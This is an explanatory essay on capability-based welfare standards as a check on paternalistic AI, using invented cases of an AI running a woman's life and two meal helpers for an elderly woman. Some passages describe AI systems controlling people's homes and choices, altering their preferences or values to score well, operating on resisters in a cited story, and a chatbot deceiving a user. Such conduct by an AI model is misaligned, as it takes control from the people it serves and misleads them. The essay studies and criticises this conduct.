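# Capability-Based Welfare Standards as a Guard Against Benevolent AI Paternalism

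## Why a contented person may still be badly off

The capability approach is a way of judging how well people's lives are going by what they are really able to do and be. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced it in 1979, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built her own version around a list of central capabilities. People have used it mostly to study poverty and development, as a broader measure than income. The main alternatives are to judge lives by how satisfied people are or by what they own.

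The choice between these standards matters for AI because a system built to do people good needs some account of what is good for them. Take an imaginary woman, Anna, whose household AI runs her life. It picks her food and her doctor, and she is healthier than she has ever been. It finds films, games and company that she enjoys. It also decides where she lives, whether she works, how to invest her money and which relatives she sees. Every month it asks how satisfied she is, and she sincerely answers nine out of ten. She is legally free to overrule it, but it controls all her accounts and doors, and she no longer knows how to manage without it.

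In the pampered-pet outcome, people are safe, comfortable and content, but a more capable guardian runs their lives and they cannot change this. Jack Williamson described this fear before the technology existed, in his story "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, July 1947). Small black robots called humanoids, whose motto is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm", arrive in a town. One asks Underhill, who sells an older make of robot, to sign over his business. He says he would rather run it, support his own family and take care of himself. The humanoid replies that its Prime Directive rules this out: "It is no longer necessary for men to care for themselves". The humanoids also plan to stop people from driving, which they consider too dangerous. By the end, humans may do nothing that carries a risk, and the humanoids operate on the brains of those who resist. One patient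 is Sledge, who invented the humanoids and then tried to stop them. After the operation he has no memory of his earlier life and says he is happy. Anyone who judges lives only by happiness would have to count his operation as a success.

The AI researcher Stuart Russell takes a less violent version of this seriously in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Discussing the book in 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he pointed to E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which everyone is looked after and nobody has useful work, and counted such a future among disasters like nuclear war and climate change. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, largely because society would otherwise have collapsed. If machines take over the work, people will no longer have that reason to learn, and Russell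 thinks the learning might decay very rapidly unless they act to maintain it.

### What each standard would have the AI do

A satisfaction standard scores a life by pleasure, contentment or the fulfilment of current preferences. The simplest form counts only pleasure. An AI applying it would leave Anna's arrangements as they are and look for ways to raise her score from nine to ten. It would hand back a decision only if deciding made her happier. The Effective Altruism Forum post *The capability approach* predicts that a godlike AI maximising happiness would put everybody on a drug drip or the equivalent. The post also objects to the standard with a more everyday example, in which its author had children expecting to be less happy as a result and does not regret it.

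Preferences look more promising, because people want many things besides pleasure. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe preference satisfaction as the dominant target in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values. The two forms of satisfaction can come apart completely. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, shows this with two periods and two bundles of goods, and his ordering carries over to a helper. Call Anna's old life A and the life the AI has arranged for her B. Suppose that she ranked A above B before the AI arrived and still does, but that the AI has so raised her spirits that she would now enjoy either life more. Write u for her enjoyment:

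u_after(A) > u_after(B) > u_before(A) > u_before(B)

She has gone from A to B and enjoys B more than she used to enjoy A, so by the pleasure standard the AI has done her good. But she preferred A to B before the change and still does, so by the preference standard it has done her harm.

An AI that served preferences would therefore give Anna her old life back if she still preferred it. Russell proposes machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences, which the machines are uncertain about at first and learn about from human behaviour. He argues that such a machine would protect autonomy because in the long run people do not want to become feeble and dependent. It would sometimes refuse to tie your shoelaces, as a parent eventually does. This protection also depends on what people still prefer. It works as long as they want independence, which Anna, as first described, no longer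 does.

An AI that learns from people's behaviour learns what they choose, which may not be what is good for them. As Sen remarks, people choose things for national pride, for a football team or for the benefit of a great aunt.

Under a resource standard, the AI would check Anna's bank balance, housing and medical cover, find them excellent and stop. The philosopher John Rawls used a wider list of "primary goods" that includes rights, liberties and opportunities as well as income. A Rawlsian would object if the AI had stripped Anna of a legal right, but it has not needed to do so. Sen makes a more basic objection, that having more resources does not always mean having a higher standard of living. In his example, one of two poor people earns and eats more than the other but is worse nourished because of a fast metabolism and a parasitic disease.

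A capability standard measures how well off people are by what they could do if they chose. An AI applying this standard would have to find out what Anna could do. It would discover that she cannot move house, take a job or change doctors without its help, and it would have a reason to change that even though she has not complained.

### Functionings, capabilities and conversion factors

A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well fed, reading or taking part in politics. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it up. A person's capability set contains all the combinations of functionings she could achieve, and from it she chooses one life. Combinations matter because someone might be able to be a parent or have a job, but not both.

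The standard illustration compares a person who fasts with one who starves. They may be equally undernourished, and so have the same functioning with respect to food, but the person who fasts could eat. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Sen's Capability Approach* gives this as a reason to record what people could achieve as well as what they do. *The capability approach* gives a gentler example that is closer to Anna's case. Two girls want to become doctors, choose the same schools and become doctors. The first girl's parents would have allowed nothing else, while the second girl's parents would have supported any choice. Most preference standards score the girls equally, but a capability standard scores the second girl higher.

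The word "real" in the definition rules out opportunities that exist only on paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes a woman who has the right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the polling station and has no transport. She has the formal freedom but lacks the capability. Anna's right to overrule her AI is also only formal.

A conversion factor is a personal or social condition that determines how far a person can turn a resource into a functioning. A bicycle gives most people transport, but not someone without legs, and it gives less to people who live where the roads are bad or to women whose neighbours disapprove of them cycling. A disabled person may have to spend much of her income on a wheelchair to get about, which leaves her less for everything else.

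Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, turned this into an argument against both satisfaction and resource standards. He imagined a disabled man who gets half as much utility (pleasure or satisfied desire) from any given income as another man does. A planner who maximises total utility will give the disabled man less money, since the other man gets more utility from it. A planner who prioritises whoever has the lowest utility will give him more. Under Rawls's principle, which considers only primary goods, his disability makes no difference to what he gets. Sen then supposes that the man is cheerful, because of a jolly disposition or low aspirations. The planner who prioritises the lowest utility now has no reason to help him either, though he can move about no better than before. Sen thinks many people would say he still has a claim to help. If he does, the claim must rest on his being unable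 to do certain basic things.

The argument appeals to intuition, so it won't persuade someone who feels no pull to help the cheerful man. But it does isolate what is troubling about Anna, who is also in a good mood and so, by a satisfaction standard, needs no help.

### When wants shrink to fit

A contented person may simply have been born cheerful, but Sen's more worrying cases involve adaptive preferences, which have shrunk or shifted to fit the options a person has. In *The Standard of Living*, he argues that hopelessness and fear of disappointment leave people who have been beaten down without the courage to want what luckier people routinely want. This doesn't show that they see no value in those things. Their few desires may then be fulfilled, and a measure based on fulfilled desires will rate them as well off. Sen's objection is that such comparisons between people are always biased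 against those who have had least, not that they are impossible.

Sen still counts happiness as one of the things that make a life go well, and desires as evidence of what people value, but he denies that either alone should determine how well off someone is. Modest wishes are not always a sign of deprivation. A man who gives up on becoming a concert pianist and takes happily to teaching has also adapted, and few would call him deprived. Sen's benchmark is what a person would value on "serious and fearless reflection", which in principle separates this kind of adaptation from the kind that hides deprivation, but is hard for an outsider to apply.

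In Sen's examples, people's wants shrink mostly as a by-product of their circumstances. The landless labourer's resignation suits the landowner, who need not have planned it. A capable AI that pursues satisfaction, by contrast, can change people's wants directly. If Anna has ten wishes and six of them are met, the AI can raise her score by meeting the other four or by getting her to forget them. The second may well be easier, and the AI could choose it without malice.

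Russell's example of the mechanism is the recommender system, the software that picks the next video. According to a summary of *Human Compatible* by Robert Wiblin, the host of 80,000 Hours, companies set these systems to maximise something like viewing time. The systems can do this by showing people what they already like, or by changing what they like, since a viewer with strong and distinctive political opinions is easier to predict and so easier to keep watching. Wiblin grants that nobody can be sure how much damage this has done. But the incentive exists, and it would be stronger for an assistant that knew Anna well and talked to her all day.

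A pure preference standard gives little basis for objecting to this, because it takes preferences as given. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the related point that expected utility theory, the usual formal account of rational choice, does not specify which preferences are acceptable. They propose aligning AI systems with norms that suit the systems' social roles and are negotiated among the people affected. That proposal is neither a satisfaction standard nor a capability standard.

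### The case for contentment

A welfarist, who holds that well-being is all that matters in judging how things stand, can answer much of this by counting only contentment that lasts and that would survive full knowledge of how it arose and what the alternatives were. This test excludes Sledge's happiness, which came from surgery, and the labourer's, which came from ignorance of anything better. If Anna passes it, the welfarist asks who is entitled to tell her that her life is going badly.

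One commenter under *The capability approach*, who works at the Happier Lives Institute but was writing in a personal capacity, defends a position of this sort. The commenter argues that life satisfaction differs from passing mood, so having children can raise one while lowering the other. People also care about freedom, knowledge, art and faith, but they must trade these off, which requires a common unit. The commenter doubts that a happiness-maximising AI would put people in a situation they saw as a nightmare. That is probably true, but it will not reassure anyone who worries about Sledge, who did not see a nightmare either.

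The two sides also argued over American women, who on average reported being happier than men in the 1970s. The post's author was confident that women today would refuse to go back, because they value the freedoms they have gained. The commenter replied that people are bad at predicting how they would feel, and that a fall in reported satisfaction needs explaining. Neither had a poll on the question, so the exchange mainly shows what each accepts as evidence.

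The stricter test has a weakness where AI is concerned, because it requires Anna to be an informed judge of her own life. Wiblin asks how people who delegate everything would become sharp and informed enough to work out what they want AIs to do. Someone who has made no serious decisions for twenty years is poorly placed to compare her life with one in which she had made them, and most of what she knows about the alternatives comes from the AI.

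Still, the welfarist is right about a person who understands the bargain, hands over her decisions and can take them back whenever she likes. Like the person who fasts, she still has the other option, so her choice is acceptable under a capability standard. The disagreement is over people who are content, perhaps even well informed, but can no longer take their decisions back.

### Three losses

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choices, or deciding in the person's place, for that person's own good. Nearly everything the humanoids do is paternalistic. But the commenter on *The capability approach* calls the approach itself deeply paternalistic, because somebody has to decide which capabilities count. The author answers that giving people options lets them decide how to use those options, whereas maximising happiness decides for them what their lives are for. Even Russell's shoelace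 rule is paternalistic by this definition, at least when an adult asks for help and the machine refuses for the adult's own good. So an AI may have to be slightly paternalistic to keep people from becoming heavily dependent.

The pampered-pet outcome is a condition that people end up in, and it combines three losses that can occur separately.

- **Fewer options.** The capability set shrinks. Underhill can no longer run a business, and soon he will not be allowed to drive. A person can suffer this loss and keep her wits and her vote, as people do when a law they could repeal forbids something.
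- **Weaker abilities.** The person becomes less able to use the options that remain. In Sen's terms a personal conversion factor has worsened, so the same money and the same legal rights now get her less. This can happen to someone who is free to switch the helper off, and who finds on doing so that she cannot cope.
- **No control over the guardian.** The person cannot dismiss, correct or replace whoever runs her life. Philosophers call it domination when someone is subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if the other never uses it.

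Russell's "gorilla problem" is the question of whether humans could keep their autonomy among machines much more intelligent than they are. Gorillas now depend on human whims for their survival and comfort, and kind treatment would not end that dependence.

A capability standard applies most directly to the first loss because it counts options. It also applies to the second if whoever uses it checks what people can do unaided. It is harder to say whether it covers the third. If an AI gave Anna back her choice of house, job and doctor, and even taught her to manage her own money, her capability set would be large when measured today, even if the AI kept the power to withdraw all of it next year.

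## A formal model of what a helper changes

To judge an AI that could take back the options it gives Anna, we have to separate what she can do herself from what she can do only because of the AI. Sen's 1985 notation helps us do this. The philosopher Alex John London and the computer scientist Hoda Heidari, both at Carnegie Mellon University, adapted it to AI systems in *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023).

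### From resources to possible lives

Sen's model, as Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, present it, begins with x, a list of the goods a person has. A function c converts the goods into their useful characteristics, as bread provides calories. The person then chooses a pattern of use, f, from the set F of patterns open to her. The result is b, a list of the functionings she achieves:

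b = f(c(x))

She may also be able to choose between bundles of goods, and X is the set of those bundles. Her capability set Q contains every b she could reach with some f in F and some x in X. In the bicycle example, c(x) is the same for every owner, but someone without legs has fewer patterns of use and so a smaller Q.

London and Heidari reuse the letter c for the person's own characteristics, and add s for the conditions of the society she lives in:

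b = f(x; s, c)

Here x covers money, housing, information and any AI system the person could buy. Her eyesight and ability to read belong to c, and roads, libraries and social norms belong to s. An older woman can read a library book if she can afford the trip (x), can see and read (c), lives where there is a library and nobody stops her from using it (s), and actually goes (f). Today she can choose x and f, but she has to take c and s, the conversion factors of the previous section, as they are.

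Evaluations of AI tools have begun to take conversion factors into account. *CARE* (2026), a framework for measuring reproductive equity, reports that the same tool gave people different capabilities depending on their profession, gender identity and prior familiarity with AI, differences that an average score would have hidden. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) uses scenarios in which fixed circumstances limit what a person can do, and tests whether a model recognises those limits and gives advice the person could act on.

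London and Heidari define an interaction as anything another person or an AI does that changes X, c or s. Both giving someone a helper and taking it away are therefore interactions.

### Basic minimums and personal values

Much of what Q contains hardly matters, such as being able to sign a form with either of two pencils. London and Heidari therefore judge Q from two points of view, one the same for everyone and one personal.

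For the shared point of view they use a list of basic capabilities. Nussbaum's has ten, among them bodily health, practical reason, affiliation and control over one's environment. A function r rates a life on each of the ten, and θ lists the minimum acceptable ratings. The set Q* contains the lives within reach that meet every minimum:

Q* = { b in Q : r(b) ≥ θ }

Excellent health cannot make up for a lack of control, because each rating has to meet its own minimum. The minimums are the same for everyone, except that a profound disability can make some level impossible for anyone to provide, so θ depends on c. Read literally, this exception would also lower the minimums for someone whose abilities had wasted away in an AI's care. A capability standard for AI would have to exclude disabilities the helper had caused from the exception.

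The personal point of view, v, rates a life on each of the person's own goals. One life beats another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. M(Q, v) contains the lives in Q that no other life in Q beats. Because v keeps the goals separate, M can include very different lives, such as one with a better career and one with more time for family.

London and Heidari intend v to represent a person's informed, considered values, and u to represent the everyday preferences she acts on without much thought. Choosing a pencil by u does no harm, but they call it a breakdown in agency when someone makes a momentous choice by a u that conflicts with her v. They use such breakdowns to explain the rare cases in which they think a helper may overrule a choice. Anna's nine out of ten could express either u or v, and a monthly satisfaction question would not show which.

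The lives in M usually also meet the basic minimums, but a person may value a life that does not. Someone might find her job so absorbing that she never takes time off, although she could. London and Heidari do not count her as deprived, just as someone who is fasting is not starving, but they would if she had no choice about her hours.

### What a helper may do, and what counts as help

Write Q′ and Q*′ for the sets after an interaction. London and Heidari give two conditions that any permissible interaction must meet.

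- **Condition 1:** Q*′ ≠ ∅. If the person could reach a life that meets every basic minimum before the interaction, she must still be able to reach at least one afterwards.
- **Condition 2:** for every b in M(Q, v) there is a b′ in Q′ with v(b′) ≥ v(b). For each of her best lives, she must still have one at least as good by her own values.

These conditions allow a helper to remove many options. London and Heidari defend the weakness of Condition 1 by arguing that it sets a floor, and that people may reasonably give up some options in return for something else. Condition 2 protects only the best lives. Suppose that Anna, on careful reflection, values the life her AI has arranged above every other. M then contains only that life, and the AI could remove all the others without breaking Condition 2. She would be protected only by Condition 1, which requires the arranged life to meet the minimums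 for practical reason and control over one's environment. It may well not meet them, since somebody else decides where she lives and whom she sees, but that depends entirely on what is on the list and where the minimums are set.

A helper also has to do some good. London and Heidari call a benefit weak if it improves Q only by u, as when a smart speaker lets people play music without finding their phone. In an article from Carnegie Mellon University, London asks how many people bought an Alexa and no longer use it. A benefit is meaningful if it improves Q* by r or M by v. An AI that plans aid routes after an earthquake can improve Q* by r, by bringing people back above a basic minimum. One that builds a web page for a small shop can improve M by v, if running a successful shop is central to the owner's life.

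### Two helpers for Ruth

The following example and all its numbers are invented. Ruth is 78, lives alone and finds shopping and cooking harder than she used to. Her two goals are company and independence. She is choosing between two AI helpers. The first is a meal service that plans, orders and delivers everything she eats. The second is a coach that plans meals with her and talks her through the steps but leaves the shopping and cooking to her. The coach is similar to an assistant that London and Heidari describe for people in early cognitive decline.

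The table lists the ways of living that Ruth can reach before she has a helper, while each helper is running, and if it stops after a year. The ratings for company and independence are her own, out of ten.

| Way of living | Company / independence | No helper yet | Meal service running | Meal service stopped | Coach running | Coach stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone at home | 3 / 9 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
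| At home, with friends to dinner on Sundays | 7 / 8 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Sheltered flat with a canteen | 5 / 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Daughter's spare room | 6 / 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| At home, with whole days free for films | 3 / 8 | no | yes | no | no | no |
| At home, cooking for her grandchildren after school | 9 / 8 | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| At home, with summers in a remote cottage | 6 / 9 | no | no | no | yes | no |
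| **Number of ways of living** | | **4** | **5** | **2** | **6** | **5** |
| **Contentment, out of ten** | | **6** | **9** | **4** | **7** | **6** |

A satisfaction standard favours the meal service, by nine to seven. It can also account for the risk that the service will stop. If each helper had an even chance of stopping, Ruth's contentment would average 6.5 with either, so someone who cared only about contentment should pick the meal service as long as the helpers were more likely than not to keep running.

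Under a resource standard, each helper counts as one more resource Ruth has. Once a helper is gone, she has the same money and kitchen as before, so neither helper appears to have left her worse off.

A capability standard that simply counted options would favour the coach, by six options to five while the helpers run and by five to two if they stop. Counting is crude because two sets of the same size can contain very different options.

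In London and Heidari's model, a helper's benefit depends on whether it changes M, the set of a person's best lives, rather than on how many lives it adds. The example assumes that every life in the table meets the basic minimums. Before she gets a helper, Ruth's best lives are living alone at home and having friends to dinner on Sundays. Neither beats the other, because the first offers more independence and the second more company. The meal service adds a life of films, which makes her very content but gives her no more company than living alone and slightly less independence. Living alone therefore beats it, so M stays the same and the benefit is weak. The coach adds two lives that beat her old best ones, so its benefit is meaningful.

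Ruth loses no option while the meal service runs, and the service meets both conditions. The only objection so far is that it does little good. But she has stopped shopping and cooking, and after a year she can no longer manage either. Her c has worsened, and Q alone does not show this because the deliveries in x have made up the difference.

### What remains if the helper stops

We can detect the exchange by comparing what Ruth could do if the helper stopped with what she could have done if she had never had it. For simplicity, we assume that she would have kept her original four options without it. We then apply Condition 2 to the whole episode, from before the helper arrived until after it has gone. The coach passes, but the meal service fails because neither the sheltered flat nor her daughter's spare room is as good by her values as what she used to have. In practice, the comparison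 has to allow for ageing, since Ruth might have given up cooking by 79 anyway. Nobody can observe the year she would have had without help, so an evaluator would need to follow similar people who had no helper.

The starting point of the comparison makes a large difference. London and Heidari treat withdrawal as a separate interaction, which means measuring it from Ruth's position while she has the helper. On that reading, ending either service breaks Condition 2, because even when the coach leaves, Ruth loses her summers in the cottage and gets nothing comparable in return. Oddly, this reading also makes every day of meal deliveries permissible, so the only wrong is done by whoever finally stops them. That person may owe Ruth notice or a replacement, but the company that let her skills lapse has contributed at least as much to her position. Comparing her with a Ruth who never had the service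 takes the company's contribution into account.

A simpler model has a similar trap. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (Parikh, 2025) measures a person's capability by the value of the best outcome she can reach. Her gain from something new, such as a bus line, is her capability with it minus her capability without it. If Ruth cares equally about her two goals, we can add up the ratings, and her best life at the start is worth 15. At that point the meal service would add nothing, and the coach would add 2, because cooking for her grandchildren is worth 17.

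If we run the same calculation after a year, taking "without" to mean that the helper stops tomorrow, the meal service scores 15 − 10 = 5, because she now depends on it and the best she can do without it is the sheltered flat. The coach scores 17 − 17 = 0, because it has already taught her what she needed to know. The calculation therefore makes the meal service look valuable and the coach useless. A company would make the same mistake if it judged its product's value by asking customers how much they would lose without it.

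### Does a risk that never comes true matter?

The meal service may never stop. Philosophers disagree about whether Ruth is worse off in that case for having nothing to fall back on.

Wolff (2004) argues in *Disability Among Equals* that she is. In his view, a good society offers people "genuine opportunities for secure functionings", where security means the absence of exceptional risk. These opportunities depend on a person's internal resources, her external resources and the structure of her society, which correspond closely to c, x and s. He gives the example of Microsoft replacing DOS with Windows, after which many blind and partially sighted people who relied on screen readers could not work until compatible readers appeared. Wolff notes that they had been vulnerable to such a change all along, though perhaps nobody had noticed. In *Interview with Jonathan Wolff* (Berges 2006), he compares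 people on temporary and permanent contracts with the same pay. He considers the temporary workers disadvantaged even if they are never out of work, but concedes that the claim is controversial when the person doesn't know about the risk.

Herington (2019), in *The Contribution of Security to Well-Being*, rejects it. He imagines two women with outwardly identical lives. One has a heart defect with a 30 percent chance of killing her each year, but nobody knows because of a laboratory mix-up. Both die at forty in a car accident. Herington thinks their lives went equally well, since the defect changed neither what happened to the first woman nor how she felt. In his view, what matters for well-being is feeling secure and believing that one is.

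If Herington is right, Ruth lost nothing by being dependent, provided she happily received her meals until she died and never worried about them. But he grants that beforehand there is strong reason to prefer the life without the defect. People who choose or design a helper must decide beforehand, so the test is useful to them whether or not he is right.

Herington also distinguishes how likely a good is to last from whether it would survive some change in circumstances. The test of what remains concerns only whether the good would survive such a change. Most people in cities could not find clean water if the supply failed, but few of them would see this as a reason to give up piped water. The test deserves more or less weight depending on how likely the helper is to stop and how quickly something else could replace it.

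AI helpers sometimes become unavailable for reasons unrelated to their users or makers. In July 2026, a Chinese government policy banning AI services that lead to emotional dependence took effect. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that some users felt an "emotional void", and ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes a woman, Li Linlin, who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. Their grief is evidence of lost contentment, but it doesn't show whether they now find it harder to make friends or find a partner than if they had never used a companion. Judging the companions by a capability standard would require that comparison.

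### Limits of the model

London and Heidari say that their model describes a person at the time of an interaction and does not follow her capabilities over a whole life. They recognize that c changes, since people learn to read by practising, and a pattern of use repeated often enough becomes a skill. They also warn that relying on an AI for something important makes a person especially vulnerable to its faults. But they leave open how long a period an evaluation should cover, and an evaluation at a single moment can miss a skill that fades over months. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an effect of this kind from an experiment in which people did better while they had AI help, then worse than a control group once it was removed.

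The model also holds v fixed. When the humanoids operated on the inventor Sledge, they broke Condition 2 by the values he held beforehand, since he could no longer resist them and nothing he valued as much took the place of that ability, but by the values he held afterwards he has the life he wants. Using the earlier values gives the right answer about Sledge, but it would also mean condemning a teacher whose pupil came to love mathematics and lost interest in the career she had planned. London and Heidari leave changes in values to later work. Until someone supplies a way to tell good changes from bad ones, the model cannot be used to judge a helper that changes what people want.

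Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, raises a related objection to London and Heidari. London and Heidari define assistance by how well it advances a life plan, but people make many of their biggest decisions before they have one. Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems. A chatbot praised them for months, promised him a publishing contract worth 100,000 yuan and sent him to a meeting that did not exist. London and Heidari can explain what was wrong there because they treat deception as a way of worsening someone's options. Ji's other example is harder for them to explain. A student chooses computer science because AI makes the training look valuable, while AI is also changing the entry-level jobs that the training leads to. Nobody has lied to the student, who may have no settled v to check the advice against. Ji would judge an AI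 by whether it helps people form, question and revise their goals.

London and Heidari offer the model as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and engineers, not as a basis for software that checks compliance automatically. They expect serious ethical and technical difficulties in automating it. One difficulty is in the formal definition of improvement. An interaction improves a set if every old life has a match in the new set that is at least as good, and some new life beats some old one. A helper that did nothing could pass this test for Q. Every life would match itself, and as long as Ruth liked one of her options more than another, some life in the "new" set would beat one in the old. The test for M avoids this problem, but it would not count a new life with more company and less independence than any of her best ones as an improvement, because that life would beat none of them. Both faults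 disappear if the second condition instead requires a new life that no old life equals or beats.

Finding out v is much harder. London and Heidari expect helpers to misjudge people's values often, which is one reason they want paternalism to be rare. Software would have to estimate v from Ruth's words and actions, and after a year with the meal service, many of those would reflect the service. An AI that both estimated and influenced her values could satisfy Condition 2 without protecting anything, by bringing her to value the life it already provided.

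## Which capabilities count, and who decides

London and Heidari's basic minimums protect Anna only if the list of capabilities behind them includes something she has lost. The list can't include everything people can do, because countless capabilities don't matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is being able to choose between two equally good brands of washing liquid. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) says we would not think a child had been stunted because nobody taught her to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on her head. If an AI treated all capabilities as equally important, it could take away Anna's choice of where to live, offer her forty new washing liquids and count the result as a large improvement.

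Some capabilities are harmful. Researchers who study domestic violence may need to know whether husbands are able to beat their wives, but nobody wants a helper to expand that ability. Trivial choices can also become important. The choice between washing liquids would matter if one brand turned out to damage people's health. So somebody has to decide which capabilities matter, and may have to revise that decision later.

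### Nussbaum's ten central capabilities

Nussbaum starts from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity. She concedes that dignity is vague, but argues that it leads to different policies than a focus on satisfaction does. Many people with severe cognitive disabilities, for example, might be satisfied without an education that develops their minds. The court cases that opened public schools to them appealed to their dignity.

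The table gives the ten capabilities that she thinks such a life requires, with a first verdict on Anna.

| Capability | What a person must be able to do or have | Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Live to the end of a normal lifespan | Passes |
| Bodily health | Have good health, enough food and adequate shelter | Passes |
| Bodily integrity | Move about freely, be safe from violence, make choices about sex and reproduction | Unclear: she is safe, but the AI controls the doors |
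| Senses, imagination and thought | Use an educated mind, speak freely, enjoy and create works of her own choice | Probably passes |
| Emotions | Love, grieve and form attachments | Unclear: the AI decides which relatives she sees |
| Practical reason | Form a conception of the good and reflect critically on the planning of her life | Seems to fail |
| Affiliation | Live with and care about others, and have their respect as an equal | Unclear |
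| Other species | Live in relation to animals, plants and nature | Passes |
| Play | Laugh, play and enjoy recreation | Passes |
| Control over one's environment | Take part effectively in politics, hold property, seek work | Seems to fail |

According to Nussbaum, a decent society must bring every citizen above an "ample" threshold in all ten central capabilities. She leaves much of the detail to each country's citizens, legislatures and courts, because countries differ. A right to free speech that suits Germany, for example, might be too restrictive in the United States. Ratti and Graves remark in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) that it is not clear where the threshold lies.

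Nussbaum's rule against compensation, which London and Heidari's separate minimums follow, is much clearer. Neither money nor more of another capability can make up for a shortfall. If a government violates a constitutional right to religious freedom, people have a claim against it even if they are comfortable, well fed and otherwise secure. Similarly, an average of the ten capabilities would probably give Anna a good score, but under Nussbaum's rule a single shortfall can count against the whole arrangement.

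Sometimes a society seems unable to provide all ten capabilities at once. Poor parents in the Indian state of Gujarat may keep their children out of school because they feel they need the children's wages to survive. Nussbaum accepts that a society may have to set priorities for a time, but still regards neglecting any of the ten as a failure of justice. By that reasoning, an AI that took over Anna's life to save her health should have a plan for returning control to her.

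In *Capabilities and Human Rights* (1997), Nussbaum argues that practical reason and affiliation organise and run through the other eight capabilities and make pursuing them truly human. This casts doubt even on the entries that Anna passes, since somebody else directs her health and her play. Ratti and Graves quote Nussbaum's remark that a society that overrides the central liberties "has delivered to its members a merely animal level of satisfaction".

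### How the wording changes the verdict

Anna's two failures are less certain than they look. The entry on practical reason requires her to be able to reflect on the planning of her life, and she has plenty of time for that. Read literally, the entry doesn't require her conclusions to have any effect, though Nussbaum's wider theory does. Nussbaum distinguishes internal capabilities, which are a person's own developed abilities, from combined capabilities, which also include the outside conditions for using them. Nussbaum's thresholds apply to combined capabilities, so Anna fails if the AI ignores whatever she decides. A developer who copied only the ten entries would miss this distinction.

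Control over one's environment has a political half and a material half. If an AI governed a country, its citizens would lack the political half, because they could not participate "effectively" in the choices that govern their lives. Anna's AI runs only a household. She can still vote, and its decisions about her home and job are not political in the ordinary sense. The material half includes holding property, which she formally does. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2003) sets a stricter test than the entry: people have a right only when they can really exercise it.

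A small revision to the material half of the entry would matter a great deal if machines did all the work. In 1997 the entry included "the right to employment", but by 2003 this had become the right to seek employment on an equal basis with others. Nobody in the town that Williamson's humanoids take over would meet the 1997 standard. Everyone there could meet the 2003 standard even if the humanoids rejected every job application, as long as people were allowed to apply and were treated equally.

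Bodily health shows the opposite effect, because a stricter definition would turn Anna's pass into a failure. Ratti and Graves point out that Nussbaum defines bodily health by what a person achieves and says little about freedom. Drawing on Jennifer Prah Ruger's work, they define health capability as the opportunity to exercise personal responsibility in health matters. Anna is healthier than ever, but her AI chooses her food and her doctor, so she doesn't meet their definition.

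Nussbaum also allows a surrogate to act for someone who cannot develop enough ability to choose, for instance by voting on that person's behalf. She has people with cognitive disabilities in mind. An AI could misuse this rule by letting Anna's judgement decline and then claiming to exercise her practical reason for her. Like London and Heidari's exception for disabilities, the rule would have to exclude any incapacity the AI had caused.

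The list still allows a sheltered life. Nussbaum wants states to respect people who prefer to live under an authoritarian religion or in an authoritarian personal relationship, provided they have certain basic opportunities and can leave. Someone could choose to live as Anna does and meet the standard for all ten capabilities, but she would still have to be able to leave after years of staying.

### Sen's refusal and Nussbaum's reply

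In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, Sen (2004) declines to supply a fixed list of capabilities because people assess them for many purposes, from measuring poverty to evaluating human rights. He thinks people need public discussion to select and weigh the relevant capabilities in each context. He compares a "fixed and final" list for every purpose to a mausoleum because later progress in understanding could not change the list.

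Nussbaum replies that without a list the approach gives no definite guidance, because telling a government to promote freedom does not help when freedoms conflict. The freedom of rich people to give as much as they like to political campaigns makes other people's votes worth less, and the freedom of businesses to pollute deprives citizens of a clean environment. A government has to say which of these freedoms are central, and in doing so it starts to write a list.

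Nussbaum put the point to Sen at a public discussion in Bielefeld in 2001. He answered that freedom is always good in itself, though people can use it badly, just as male strength is good although men can use it to beat women. She was not satisfied, because some freedoms, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race, are unjust by definition, and calling them good in themselves seems absurd to her.

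Nussbaum also considers letting each nation write its own list, but objects that if education for girls matters, it also matters in countries that deny it. She expects people to revise her list and settle the details locally, so it is less rigid than Sen's mausoleum metaphor suggests.

The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns thinks part of the dispute comes from a confusion. In *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* (Robeyns 2017), she separates the capability approach in general, which can't be reduced to one list, from particular theories and applications, each of which needs some selection. On her reading, Sen accepts selection for a particular purpose but wants the people affected to have a say in it. An AI's specification, meaning the instructions or objective its developers give it, is a particular application. Developers therefore still have to select capabilities even if they accept Sen's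 case against a universal list, but his case raises the question of who should make the selection.

### Robeyns's procedure

Robeyns proposed a procedure in a 2003 article on gender inequality. It tells people how to choose a list and leaves the contents open.

1. Write the list down, discuss it and defend it.
2. Explain the method that produced it and why that method is suitable.
3. Choose a level of detail that suits the context. A philosophical argument can use more abstract entries than a survey.
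4. If the list is for measurement or policy, draw it up in at least two stages. Start with an ideal list that ignores limits on data and feasibility, then make a practical one.
5. Check that nothing important is missing and that no entry is just a part of another.

The fourth step would be especially useful for AI. A company can easily measure whether Anna takes her medicine, but it would struggle to measure whether she could run her own life. If its engineers wrote only a practical list, they might leave out that ability without anyone noticing. With both lists, outsiders could see what the company had dropped and ask why.

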